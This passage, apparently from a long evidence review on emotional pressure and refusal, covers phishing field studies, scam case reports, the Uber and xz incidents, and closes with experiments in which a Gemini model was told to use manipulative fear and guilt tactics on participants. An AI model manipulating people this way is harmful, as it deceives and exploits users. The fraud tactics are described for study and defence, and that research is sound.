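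Across the eight strategies, a strategy's effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with its effect on signing (r = 0.18). With only eight strategies, a correlation had to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link. In a first experiment with 15 conditions, the correlation was close to zero (0.05), which makes the result more convincing.

The strategies increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition. These people had not refused to sign it, and the conversation prompted them to act on their own judgement. The finding therefore doesn't support the claim about override, even though different things seem to change people's minds and their actions.

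Facts about an action can also persuade people to take it. In another of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each, any of which they could donate to Save the Children. An AI system that explained what donations achieve raised the share of the bonus donated by 21.3 percentage points, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6. This resembles the finding that fear appeals work better when they state that the recommended action is effective. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of facts from that of emotion, because participants also rated the AI system higher than the fundraisers on stirring their emotions, and a concrete account of how a pound helps a sick child is both informative and moving.

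Outside experiments, people seldom have to choose between emotional appeals and rational argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) sorted replies in debates by whether they used logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility. Only about 1 percent relied on emotion alone, and these persuaded people 42 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for replies that combined all three. The writers chose how to argue, so the combined replies may have done better because better writers used more techniques. The man who rang the clerk also combined logic, emotion and credibility.

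### A fair comparison for someone who has decided to refuse

All these studies concern products, policies, candidates or good causes. Participants had very little to lose by changing their minds, and most had no reason to suspect that agreeing would harm them. A clerk who has been warned about fraud knows that a persuasive caller may be dangerous because he is persuasive, so she could take a long list of facts as a warning sign.

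A fair comparison of emotional appeals and rational arguments would have to meet the four conditions for a decisive study. It would also have to allow both the same false claims, or allow no false claims at all. If refusing is right, honest arguments for giving in will usually be weak, whereas an emotional appeal may rest on a frightening lie. An experiment that compared the lie with the honest argument would mostly measure the advantage of lying.

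In the clerk's case, researchers could use a simulated payment system and four versions of a second call. The first caller calmly repeats that the company will miss payroll, and the second says the same thing in a panic. The third calmly adds the best reasons available, and the fourth adds those reasons in a panic. If the strong claim about emotion is correct, panic will produce more reversals than the first version, but extra reasons will not.

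The two appeals would need equal preparation. If a polished frightening script were compared with a dull argument, or the reverse, the result could reflect the quality of the writing rather than the type of appeal. Researchers could develop each appeal with the same number of trial runs, then check that the panicked call frightened people and that they thought the reasons were good. They should also limit the number of claims and give people time to examine them, so that the argument can't succeed by presenting more than people can check. Because the match between an appeal and the basis of a refusal could affect the result, they would also have to record whether each person's refusal rested mainly on reasons or on feelings.

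Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between reversal rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If 5 percent reverse themselves after the plain call and 10 percent after the panicked one, that is about 430 in each group. Telling emotion apart from argument could take many more. If 10 percent give in to panic and 8 percent to extra reasons, each group needs about 3,200 people. That is still far fewer than the 76,977 who took part in the 2025 experiments on political persuasion.

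## Scam and phishing experiments

People who buy a worthless product or type their password into a fake website usually regret it. The requests in scam experiments are therefore more like the one the payments clerk should refuse than those in experiments on vaccination or political opinions. In the laboratory, researchers arouse emotion and then show people dishonest offers. In workplaces, they send staff simulated phishing emails, which appear to come from a trusted sender, and record who clicks.

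### Misleading advertisements after a rigged game

Kircanski and colleagues tested whether arousal makes people more willing to buy falsely advertised products. They recruited 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40, and randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of a computer game in which quick key presses won money or avoided losing it. In the exciting version, players lost a fairly large sum early in each round and then gradually won money, to the sound of clapping or a cash register. In the upsetting version, they won a fairly large sum and then gradually lost money, to boos and buzzers. In the calm version, players won or lost little money and the game made no sounds.

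After each of the eight rounds, participants spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had designated as misleading. One greatly exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they believed the claim and how likely they were to buy the product.

| Difference from the calm game (margin of error) | Exciting game | Upsetting game |
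|---|---|---|
| Intention to buy | 0.49 (0.08 to 0.90) | 0.50 (0.09 to 0.91) |
| Belief in the advertisement | 0.07 (−0.32 to 0.46) | 0.23 (−0.20 to 0.66) |

Both kinds of arousal increased people's stated intention to buy, but neither detectably changed belief. Kircanski and colleagues suggest that the upsetting game may have worked by making people angry, although they did not ask participants which emotions they felt. The effect on intention was statistically significant only among older adults, but it did not differ significantly between the two age groups, so the result does not show that only older people are vulnerable.

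This result comes close to override, because arousal seems to have changed what people were inclined to do without changing what they believed. It fits Loewenstein's theory of visceral factors. However, the estimated effects on belief are imprecise. In the upsetting version, the margin of error includes an effect on belief as large as the effect on intention.

Doubting an advertisement is also different from deciding not to buy. The researchers asked people how likely they would be to buy the product if it were available nearby and cost didn't matter. Someone who doubts that a gadget saves fuel might reasonably want to try it on those terms. Participants had not decided beforehand to refuse, and they didn't buy anything.

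A more serious weakness is that the main analysis included only 139 of the 231 participants. Kircanski and colleagues included people from the exciting and upsetting groups only if their arousal rose by at least half a point in the intended direction, and people from the calm group only if theirs rose by less than half a point. They chose these thresholds in advance, but the analysis still compared people who react strongly to a game with people who stay calm during one. Excitable people might be keener on new products even when nothing has excited them.

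The researchers found no significant differences between the people they kept and those they excluded in characteristics measured beforehand, such as memory and attitudes to financial risk. The effect on intention was weaker when they included everyone. They interpret this as evidence that arousal caused the effect, since people who were not aroused should not be affected. But the effect would also have weakened if the way they selected people had produced it.

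### Which phishing emails people fall for

Simulated phishing records what people do. For *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) spent a year sending more than 13,000 fake emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 companies owned by the same European group. About 5.1 percent of the emails led to an unsafe action, such as clicking a link or submitting personal information.

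The researchers labelled each email by the feelings it appealed to and other features. Appeals to helpfulness had the strongest correlation with unsafe actions (0.070), followed by emails that seemed to come from inside the company (0.060) and emails with personal details (0.046). The correlation for fear was only 0.020. Appeals to greed, urgency and authority were not significantly correlated with unsafe actions.

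The 13,000 emails came from only 31 templates, and each template combined several features, so these results only tentatively suggest that attackers do better by asking for help than by frightening people. Below are the success rates that Tóth and colleagues give for each template, weighted by how many groups of employees received it.

| Share of emails that succeeded | Appealed to fear | Did not appeal to fear |
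|---|---|---|
| Appealed to helpfulness | 12.9% (2 templates) | 5.8% (4 templates) |
| Did not appeal to helpfulness | 3.9% (9 templates) | 4.3% (16 templates) |

Fear was associated with more unsafe actions only because two of the frightening templates also appealed to helpfulness. Among templates without that appeal, the frightening ones led to slightly fewer unsafe actions than the rest.

The result for helpfulness is almost as fragile. It depends largely on two widely used templates, one asking staff to update their personal details for HR and the other asking for a quick approval. Without them, the remaining appeals to helpfulness succeeded about 4.2 percent of the time, the same as emails with no such appeal, although removing the most successful examples would make any category look worse. The most direct request for help, "Can you assist me with this?", fooled only 0.8 percent of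 recipients. People may have responded to the two successful templates because updating details and approving things are ordinary parts of a job.

Tóth and colleagues' results are less certain than their extremely small p-values suggest. Thousands of emails provide good evidence about how often each template works, but the evidence about appeals to helpfulness comes from only six templates. They checked their results with a model that allowed for differences between employees and between months, but not between templates.

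An email may also not evoke the emotion it is labelled with. In *Impact of Emotions on User Behavior Toward Phishing Emails*, Tóth, Limonova and colleagues asked 51 people to imagine receiving six phishing emails, rate their feelings, and say how likely they would be to click. Security specialists had classified a fake Google security warning as frightening, but participants mainly found it irritating and surprising. Some said they already knew the trick and found it boring. Participants' stated likelihood of clicking correlated more strongly with interest (0.51) than with fear (0.28).

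*An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) also relied on what people said they would do. People said "yes" to a phishing message 67 percent of the time when it appealed to greed, 42 percent when it appealed to fear and 25 percent when it appealed to authority, with only 12 answers for each appeal. The most common explanation for saying yes was an "emotional response", but this category included comments such as "I like discounts", which also gives a reason.

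### Field experiments that separate the features

A better design tests every combination of features by assigning people to them at random. Ryan Wright and colleagues came close to this in 2014, when they tested six persuasion techniques on 2,624 students using 64 versions of a phishing email. Students were more likely to give away their login details when the email used liking, scarcity, social proof (pointing out that other people had complied) or reciprocity (offering something in return). Liking had the largest effect, while appeals to authority made students less likely to comply. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) summarises this experiment and several others.

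In 2018, Emma Williams and colleagues found the opposite for authority when they analysed simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public organisation. Both authority and urgency were associated with more clicks, and authority had the stronger effect. Employees may have more to lose by ignoring a manager than students do by ignoring an administrator. But Williams and colleagues compared only nine emails, so, like Tóth and colleagues, they had difficulty separating the effects of different features.

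Tian and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of arousal most directly, by sending phishing emails to 474 students. They independently varied how pleasant the emails were, how arousing they were, and how certain they made people feel. Pleasant emails and emails that created uncertainty got more clicks, but arousal had no significant effect. This counts against the idea that phishing works mainly by getting people worked up. However, an email is probably much less arousing than an angry voice on the phone, and 474 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

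Relevance to the recipient often seems to matter more than emotional tone. In 2017, Sanjay Goel and colleagues sent eight versions of a phishing email to 7,225 students. The version that threatened students' course registration got clicks from 37.3 percent of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3 percent across all versions. It was probably alarming, but students also had good reason to deal with a registration problem. Goel and colleagues concluded that fitting the message to the recipient's circumstances had the most powerful effect, while the effect of describing a gain or a loss depended on the context.

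*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a study of 12,511 employees at a financial technology firm. Seven percent clicked on emails rated easy to recognise as phishing, and 15 percent clicked on those rated hard. The hard emails contained few errors and closely resembled messages the staff would expect at work, so an employee who clicked on one may have been calm.

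An even larger study, *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), tested 26 cues of five types with more than 50,000 Walmart employees, 7.22 percent of whom clicked. Early results from a follow-up survey suggest that clicking did not differ between the types of cue, which also provides little support for focusing on particular features.

### Urgency and time pressure

An email that claims time is short may not have the same effect as a real shortage of time. Tóth and colleagues found no relationship between urgent wording and unsafe actions, whereas Williams and colleagues found that urgent emails got more clicks. Wright's experiment provides better evidence because it assigned the scarcity message at random. But scarcity can make an offer more desirable as well as make people hurry.

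The evidence on people who are actually under time pressure is more consistent. Wright and colleagues (2023) sent four simulated phishing emails to 133 employees in a university's finance division, whose jobs were probably similar to the clerk's. Employees in workgroups under more time pressure were more susceptible. The researchers did not assign the pressure at random, so busy groups may have differed in other ways, such as receiving more legitimate requests that resembled the fake ones. Xuecong Lu and colleagues (2026) also found that people were worse at detecting phishing while multitasking with a heavy memory load.

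A participant in *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) said, "If I was really busy, I would just click on the link." This fits the two-route models of persuasion and doesn't require strong emotion. The hurried person probably never notices that there is anything to refuse, so the pressure has no earlier refusal to override.

Urgent wording can also direct attention to the wrong part of a message. A 2011 survey by Arun Vishwanath and colleagues covered students who had received real phishing emails. Students who paid more attention to urgency cues and the subject line were more likely to respond, while those who paid more attention to the sender and the grammar were less likely to. The survey can't establish whether the attention or the decision to respond came first, because someone who had already decided to respond might have paid less attention to the sender.

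A deadline may also be a good reason to act quickly. If payroll really does close in ten minutes, even a calm clerk should consider the harm of waiting. But if she can call the supplier in two minutes, the deadline is no reason to skip the call, though fear could stop her from noticing that she has time.

Kircanski and colleagues recommend that people who can't avoid a high-pressure sales meeting commit beforehand to waiting until the next day to decide. Such a commitment is a resolution in Holton's sense. Waiting would help if arousal made the offer attractive, but Kircanski and colleagues did not test whether people keep such commitments or make better decisions when they do.

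### What people feel when a phishing email arrives

Most workplace studies record clicks but not feelings. *I didn't know I would be this excited not to be scammed* (Weidhaas, von Preuschen and Distler, 2026) studied both in 41 people who acted out their first day as an event coordinator at a university. Participants worked alone in an office and had an hour to complete ten tasks, with a bonus for doing them carefully. They knew the study was about emotions in cybersecurity, but not that they would receive a phishing email partway through. The researchers watched by webcam and then interviewed them.

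| What participants did | Number |
|---|---|
| Recognised the phishing email and did not click | 22 |
| Did not recognise it, but did not click | 7 |
| Clicked, but did not enter any data | 8 |
| Clicked and entered data | 4 |

Weidhaas and colleagues conclude that negative emotions led people to stop and detect the phishing attempt. Many of those who recognised it had found the email an unwelcome interruption. The four people who entered data treated the email as a problem to solve, and some felt a sense of accomplishment afterwards. Their behaviour looks more like conscientious people finishing a task than fear overriding a refusal.

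However, unpleasant feelings did not always protect people. According to Aalto University's *Emotions help explain why people click phishing emails*, some participants clicked because they worried that they had made a mistake earlier or that their manager would be angry if they ignored the message. They feared losing face with colleagues even though they knew the job was part of a study. Weidhaas told the university that anxiety, worry and nervousness do not help people recognise a scam.

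These findings are compatible if a feeling's effect depends on what the person thinks the feeling is about, as theories that treat feelings as information predict. Irritation at an odd message can make someone suspicious of it, while worry about an unfinished task gives them a reason to follow the message's instructions.

Three of the eight people who clicked without entering data reported feeling suspicious. This is about as close as the experiment comes to showing emotion overriding a refusal, but suspicion is not a decision to refuse, and some people may click to find out whether a link is genuine. Weidhaas and colleagues report no one who recognised the email as phishing and then complied. But the email's wording was mild (for example, "please fill in your details"), and an email could not argue with people who hesitated, as the man who rang the clerk could.

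*Falling for Phishing* (2021) provides more direct evidence that people sometimes act despite noticing a warning. It concludes that emotional attachment to an email can make people respond impulsively and ignore signs of phishing they have noticed. For example, someone waiting for news about a job might consider the sender's strange address less important than the offer. But deciding that a warning sign doesn't matter is still a judgement, even if emotion influenced it.

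The same work found that anger can put people at risk even after they have recognised a phishing email. Some wanted to click its "unsubscribe" link so they would never receive another. They had rejected the original request but were willing to do something else that an attacker might want. Many probably didn't realise that the link was unsafe, and knowing this could have stopped them.

The interviews are limited evidence of how feelings affected behaviour. Weidhaas and colleagues asked people to explain their behaviour after they knew about the phishing email, and calm people tend to underestimate how much their feelings influenced them. The researchers also did not assign feelings at random. People who are better at spotting phishing may become suspicious because they have seen something wrong, so their skill could explain both the suspicion and the refusal. The group that entered data had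 only four people, so the experiment is more useful for suggesting explanations than for comparing how common they are.

### Does training help people refuse?

Tóth and colleagues report that their training programme halved the success rate of phishing emails. Employees who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to their normal work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5 percent in January, before the mandatory training began, to an average of about 4.2 percent in the last three months of the year.

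But the study had no untrained group for comparison. The emails varied from month to month, and between 0 and 36 percent of recipients fell for them depending on the template, so much of the fall could be due to later emails being easier to spot. Receiving a fake email most months might also make people more careful without a course. The lowest rate, 2.8 percent, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

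Tóth and colleagues also write that employees who received feedback after falling for an email were 70 percent less likely to repeat the mistake. The figure seems to come from their finding that about 70 percent of people who fell for one email never fell for another. But most people would not have been fooled twice anyway. Suppose every employee received ten emails, had a 5.1 percent chance of falling for each, and learned nothing from their mistakes. Among those fooled at least once, the share fooled exactly once would be

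(10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹) / (1 − 0.949¹⁰) ≈ 0.78

So about 78 percent would never repeat the mistake even if the training had no effect. The true figure without training would probably be lower, because some people are more easily fooled than others, but the 70 percent figure is not evidence that the feedback worked.

In an earlier field study, from 2013, Jansson and von Solms sent simulated phishing emails to 25,579 users at a South African institution and showed a warning to anyone who responded unsafely. Unsafe responses fell by about 43 percent from the first week to the second. This result has a similar problem, because users may have warned one another about the exercise.

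According to Tóth and colleagues, a 2022 study by Lain and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that voluntary training after a click did not help, and in some cases made people more susceptible. Tóth and colleagues suggest that their own results were better because their training was mandatory. That is possible, but their study can't establish it because it had no untrained group.

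Rozema and Davis randomly assigned 6,023 employees to mandatory training with a lecture and quiz, 6,026 to the same training with interactive exercises, and 462 to a control group that received no training until after the study. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email. Training had no significant effect on clicking or on reporting the email, and the interactive exercises did not help.

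With only 462 people in the control group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. If about 10 percent of untrained people click, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of roughly 4 percentage points, so it would probably have detected a halving but could easily have missed a fall to 8 percent. This is good evidence that one round of training does not halve clicking, but the experiment didn't test a year of simulated emails and immediate feedback. Rozema and Davis also cite several other large workplace studies, including one of more than 19,500 healthcare employees, as consistently finding little benefit.

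Hydari and colleagues examined whether people learn from a training page that appears immediately after they click on a simulated phishing email. They analysed 192,840 such emails received by 19,341 university employees over nearly four years. Employees who had clicked on one email fell for the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. Most of this gap seems to reflect lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the training page made someone between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time.

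They suggest that a friendly page with no penalty may teach people that clicking is safe. Consistent with this, employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within 10 seconds. But employees weren't randomly assigned to read the page, so those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Weidhaas, by contrast, worries that simulated phishing makes people ashamed and afraid of the consequences, and recommends discussing real phishing emails openly with an expert. Neither study tested whether punishing people reduces clicking.

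The content of the training may matter. In Hydari and colleagues' data, the increase in later clicking almost disappeared when the training page explained the role of emotions or mental shortcuts and encouraged people to report suspicious emails. However, the data covered only 17 email campaigns, and the pages differed in several ways at once. The explanation of emotions also appeared only after emails that aroused curiosity, so its benefit might not extend to frightening ones.

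A randomised experiment by Matthew Jensen and colleagues (2017) provides some support for teaching people to pause. They gave 355 university students and staff mindfulness training, rules for spotting phishing or no training, and later sent them a phishing email. About 7.5 percent of the mindfulness group gave away their login details, compared with 13.4 percent of those who had learned rules. The experiment was small and tested people only ten days after training, but the result fits the evidence that people often click because they are not paying close attention.

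Organisations can also benefit when only some employees recognise an attack, because a quick report can let the security team warn everyone else or block the message. Rozema and Davis grouped employees by the training and the email they had received. In 36 to 55 percent of these groups, someone reported the email before anyone clicked on it. Training did not significantly increase this share either.

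## Reports of real scams and pressure campaigns

Real frauds involve bigger losses and longer pressure than an ethics board would allow in an experiment. *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a victim who made 403 payments in a year and lost over £72,000. Mothership (2026) reported that a 75-year-old woman in Singapore sent about S$600,000 over three or four years to a man who claimed to be Elon Musk and said he needed help to save his business. Some victims kept paying after their bank, family or the police had warned them, which makes them more like the payments clerk than most people in experiments are. But fraudsters lie, build trust and arouse feelings all at once, so it is hard to tell from a case report which of these made the victim pay.

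### What fraudsters say on the phone

The NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) analysed undercover recordings of calls from American fraudsters. Investigators had taken over the phone lines of elderly people whom fraudsters often called, and answered as if they were the victims. In 128 transcripts, the researchers counted 1,103 attempts at influence, or between eight and nine per transcript, and identified 13 tactics.

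| Tactic | Times used | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Promising wealth or prizes | 248 | 22% |
| Making the offer seem rare | 168 | 15% |
| Claiming to represent a known business | 121 | 11% |
| Acting like a friend | 99 | 9% |
| Frightening or intimidating the person | 42 | 4% |
| Posing as an authority | 25 | 2% |

The recordings are good evidence of what fraudsters try, but not of what works, because the investigators were never going to pay. Fraudsters probably keep the tactics that bring in money, but they may just be copying ordinary sales methods, since the researchers found nearly all the same tactics on television shopping channels.

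Fear may be rare in these calls because most callers were selling something, such as investments, coins or holidays. Other frauds rely more on fear. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes callers who pose as bank staff and then transfer the victim to a fake official, who accuses the victim of money laundering. In the first half of 2026, people in Singapore lost S$90.8 million to scammers posing as officials.

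One fraudster told the American researchers that his pitch put victims in "a haze of ether" and that he tried to sell them as much as he could before it wore off. This fits Loewenstein's point that high-pressure sellers want an immediate answer because feelings fade. But the haze could have been excitement, confusion or a false belief that the victim had not yet checked.

The researchers also surveyed people who had definitely lost at least $1,000 to fraud. Investment fraud victims answered 58 percent of finance questions correctly, while non-victims answered 41 percent correctly. Perhaps the victims knew enough to avoid the fraud but failed to use that knowledge at the time, which would be close to override. The researchers thought it more likely that knowing about investments doesn't help people recognise persuasion tactics. The victims were also richer and better educated than the comparison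 group. Non-victims who were probably active investors scored 48 percent, and the difference between their score and the victims' narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Victims who had doubts

For the Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009), psychologists at the University of Exeter interviewed 30 people in Britain, most of whom had lost money to a scam. They concluded that victims often act "against their own better judgement". One victim had definitely not intended to respond at first, but did so during an emotionally difficult period and said, "I think it's pure desperation that made me do it."

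This is one of the clearest accounts of a strong feeling reversing a refusal. But the person also said the offer gave them hope, which may have made it seem more believable. The interview doesn't show whether, when they paid, they still thought they should refuse.

Other victims had doubts without describing any strong emotion. One man sent £12 to claim a prize of about £5,800, although he said he knew he would not get it. He called the payment a small risk. If he thought there was even a 1 in 480 chance that the prize was real, he could expect to break even on average:

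12 / 5,800 ≈ 1 / 480

Anyone who thought the offer had better odds than that could calmly calculate that it was worth paying. They would be wrong, because the real chance is essentially zero and people who reply tend to get more requests.

Another victim deleted the same message every other day for a long time, then replied, probably out of curiosity. A woman who threw away most scam letters said she occasionally answered one while thinking it was rubbish and she was a fool. She seems to have acted against a judgement she still held, but calmly, like Austin's diner with the ice cream, rather than in a panic.

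Some victims kept their decision secret. One did not tell her husband because he would probably have called her a fool. The psychologists suggest that such people partly knew they were making a mistake. But someone who fully believed in the offer might also hide it to avoid an argument.

Doubts seem to be common among scam victims. The Australian bank CommBank surveyed 3,157 people for *Why scams still succeed* (2026) and found that 30 percent of scam victims had suspected a scam but went ahead anyway. Suspecting a scam is different from deciding to refuse, though the bank describes scams as "designed to override instinct". Among the victims, 56 percent said the scam had worked because it seemed legitimate, and 87 percent made no independent checks before they discovered the truth. Many of them had thought checking was unnecessary.

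Most people who avoided a scam had also been suspicious. They seem to have differed from the victims in acting on their suspicion, but the survey can't show whether emotion stopped the victims from doing so. Victims may also remember more suspicion than they felt, since the warning signs are obvious once someone knows about the fraud.

Surveys miss many victims. When the American researchers asked people whose losses they had already verified, only 20 to 60 percent said they had been defrauded, depending on the question. Some did not realise it, and others were embarrassed. If the most embarrassed victims are those who acted against their own judgement, surveys will underestimate how often this happens.

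### Victims who paid after a warning

Some people pay scammers even after a warning has given them a reason to refuse, and this happens often enough that Singapore passed a law to deal with it. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025), a government minister's speech introducing the bill, describes a 64-year-old woman who sent about $400,000 to a supposed oil-rig worker who had promised to marry her. She kept paying for about two years, although her family and the police tried to convince her that it was a scam. A 33-year-old man lost $200,000 in a fake investment scheme run by a woman he had met online. After banks and the police had spoken to him, he tried to borrow more money from his parents.

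According to Sun, victims like these "refused to believe" that they were being scammed. They had heard the argument for refusing but had not accepted it. Love or hope may well have kept them from giving up their false belief, but if so, emotion affected their judgement instead of making them act against it. The police's arguments eventually convinced both of them, after several attempts.

The Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets police restrict a person's bank accounts for 30 days at a time, up to about six months, while they try to change the person's mind. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports that police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026. Police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, two had run for the full six months, and nine were still in force. Police can extend an order only if they think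 the person still needs persuading. Intense fear or excitement seldom lasts for six months, so a lasting false belief or attachment better explains the two longest cases.

British victims who ignored their bank's warnings also seem to have believed the fraudster. Which?'s *The Psychology of Scams* draws on 2022 interviews with 20 people who had transferred money to fraudsters. Ruth, 54, who said she had been calm, lost £9,000 to a man who claimed to be from her bank. He told her which warnings would appear on her screen and how to get past them, so each warning made him more convincing.

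Another victim, Susan, was looking after her seriously ill father when she got a message that seemed to come from her daughter. She thought the cashier at her bank had asked whether the request was genuine, but at the time she was sure it was. Stress may have stopped her from examining the message, as two-route models of persuasion would predict, but it did not make her pay someone she believed to be a fraudster.

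Which?, a consumer organisation, was campaigning for banks to refund victims, so it had a reason to emphasise how hard scams are to resist. Its interviews still suggest that on-screen warnings may fail because the fraudster has often explained them away in advance.

Some victims also mislead their bank. According to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Publishes Findings on Banks’ Response to Romance Fraud* (2025), the FCA's review found that 42 percent of romance-fraud victims hid the real reason for a payment when asked. They may have known that the bank would object, or they may have been following the fraudster's instructions. Bella, a victim interviewed by Which?, left cryptocurrency out of her payment reference because the fraudster told her that mentioning it might cause legal problems.

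Most of this evidence comes from people who ignored a warning, but an Australian programme also counted those who heeded one. Police in Western Australia looked for people sending money to five West African countries, and officials wrote to those who might be victims of fraud. WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* reports that 72 percent of people stopped sending money after a first letter in 2014–15. Of those who carried on and got a second letter, 50 percent then stopped. In a similar programme in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, about 60 percent stopped for at least six weeks, according to Scamwatch.

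Neither programme had a comparison group that received no letter. Some recipients would have stopped sending money anyway, and some were probably sending it for legitimate reasons. The figures therefore don't measure how many people the letters persuaded, but they give no reason to think that most victims are unable to respond to a warning.

The evidence of override would be much stronger if a victim had accepted a warning, resolved to stop, and then paid again while still believing it was a scam. The closest case is the woman who answered letters she considered rubbish, but she described no strong emotion.

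### Repeated login prompts at Uber

Many companies ask staff to use their phones to approve each login, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. An intruder who has the password can send approval requests repeatedly until the employee accepts one. Security specialists call this "MFA fatigue", after multi-factor authentication, the general name for such extra checks.

In September 2022, an intruder got into Uber's internal systems. According to Uber's public statement, the intruder had probably bought a contractor's password and then repeatedly tried to log in. Each time, the contractor received a request to approve the login, and eventually approved one. Someone who claimed to be the intruder told security researchers that he had sent requests for over an hour, then posed as Uber's IT staff and told the contractor that approving one would make them stop.

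Uber's statement gives the order of events, but not what the contractor felt. The contractor may have been exasperated, believed the message from IT, or approved the request by mistake, so the word "fatigue" assumes an explanation. It is also unclear whether the contractor had decided to refuse, since people often ignore notifications without thinking about them. Repetition alone could also explain the approval, as it could with the clerk's thirty calls.

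Some login systems now require users to type in a number from the login screen before they can approve a request. This makes it harder for a tired, annoyed or careless user to let an intruder in with one tap.

### The xz back door

The pressure in the xz case lasted much longer. XZ Utils is free file-compression software that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In 2022, people using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's public mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to hand over some control.

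Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems and other things had limited how much he could do. He said Jia Tan, who had been contributing useful work, might take on a bigger role. Jia Tan later gained permission to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a back door that could have let an attacker into affected computers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the back door the following month after noticing that logins were unusually slow.

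The messages and the back door are public. Many investigators think Kumar and Ens were working with Jia Tan, partly because they had almost no other history online, but nobody has publicly proved who was behind the accounts.

Collin's feelings are better documented than the Uber contractor's. He described his strain almost two years before anyone knew about the attack, so he could not have been explaining away a mistake. But his message doesn't show that the complaints caused him to share control. He was already working with Jia Tan and, as an overstretched volunteer, had good reason to accept help from someone who seemed competent. He also didn't say he had decided against sharing control. Pressure may have hurried his decision, but the decision was bad mainly because Jia Tan had deceived him.

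### Why successful scams don't reveal a success rate

Americans reported losing almost $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $8.6 billion to investment fraud, $929 million to romance fraud and $797.9 million to criminals posing as government officials. The larger losses to investment fraud might mean that hope is more powerful than fear, but investors may also have more money to lose and, as CyberScoop points out, the figures include only crimes that people reported.

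Business email compromise, the category closest to the fraud against the clerk, cost Americans $3 billion. The Singapore police describe a common version in which an employee receives what looks like a supplier's invoice with new bank details. The employee may pay it calmly, as routine work.

Loss figures also leave out the attempts that failed. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 frightening calls and 500 calm ones to payments clerks.

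| | Frightening calls | Calm calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 10,000 | 500 |
| Clerks who paid | 100 | 20 |
| Success rate | 1% | 4% |

A calm call was four times as likely to succeed as a frightening one, but someone who read only the reports of successful frauds would find 100 frightened clerks and 20 calm ones, and might conclude that fear works best. The difference in success rates would not prove that calmness made the calls work, because fraudsters might save their calm calls for clerks who seem easier to fool.

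Researchers can ask about failed attempts in surveys, but people don't notice or remember all of them. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025*, 26 percent of British adults said that fraudsters posing as a business had targeted them, and 2 percent said they had fallen victim. For purchase fraud, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, the figures were 11 percent and 9 percent. Purchase fraud looks far more successful at least partly because people who decide not to buy seldom find out that the seller was a fraudster. In a Which? survey, about four in ten people who had experienced a phone scam said they had lost money, so many had probably forgotten the calls they ignored.

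A simulated scam avoids this problem because the organisers know how many people they called. Singapore's police ran a six-month trial in 2026 using automated calls with scripts closely based on real scams in which callers pose as officials. Nearly 5,000 people had taken part by late August. If organisers randomly assigned frightening and calm versions of such a call, they could compare the success rates.

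## Experiments with AI systems that use emotional tactics

Experiments with AI systems, like simulated scam calls, let researchers record failed attempts as well as successful ones. Researchers can also randomly choose who talks to a manipulative system, as Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

### Telling a model to manipulate people

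The experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Every participant received a one-sided case, either on cards or from one of two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told one version to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. They gave the other a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or make things up.

In the investment experiments, for example, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, heard the case for one of the funds, and divided the money again. They could then stake a small bonus on their choice.

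Both versions of the model generally persuaded people more than the cards did on policy and investments. They did less well on health, where participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and US on most outcomes, so none of the figures is a general measure of how easy people are to manipulate.

An automated check for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes (strengthening a view, reversing it, agreeing to sign a petition and donating money). On the other topics, the instructions to manipulate gave a clear advantage in only two cases, making people more likely to strengthen their view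 about investments and to reverse their preference between supplements.

This is evidence against the idea that adding emotional pressure to a case makes it much more persuasive. But about 70 percent of the replies from the model instructed to manipulate contained none of the eight tactics. Both versions also gave arguments, and the number of facts in a conversation may matter more than emotional pressure, as it seemed to in the experiments on political persuasion. One of the Indian topics was farm subsidy reform, and a chatbot seems unlikely to cause strong fear about that.

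### Why fear and guilt went with less persuasion

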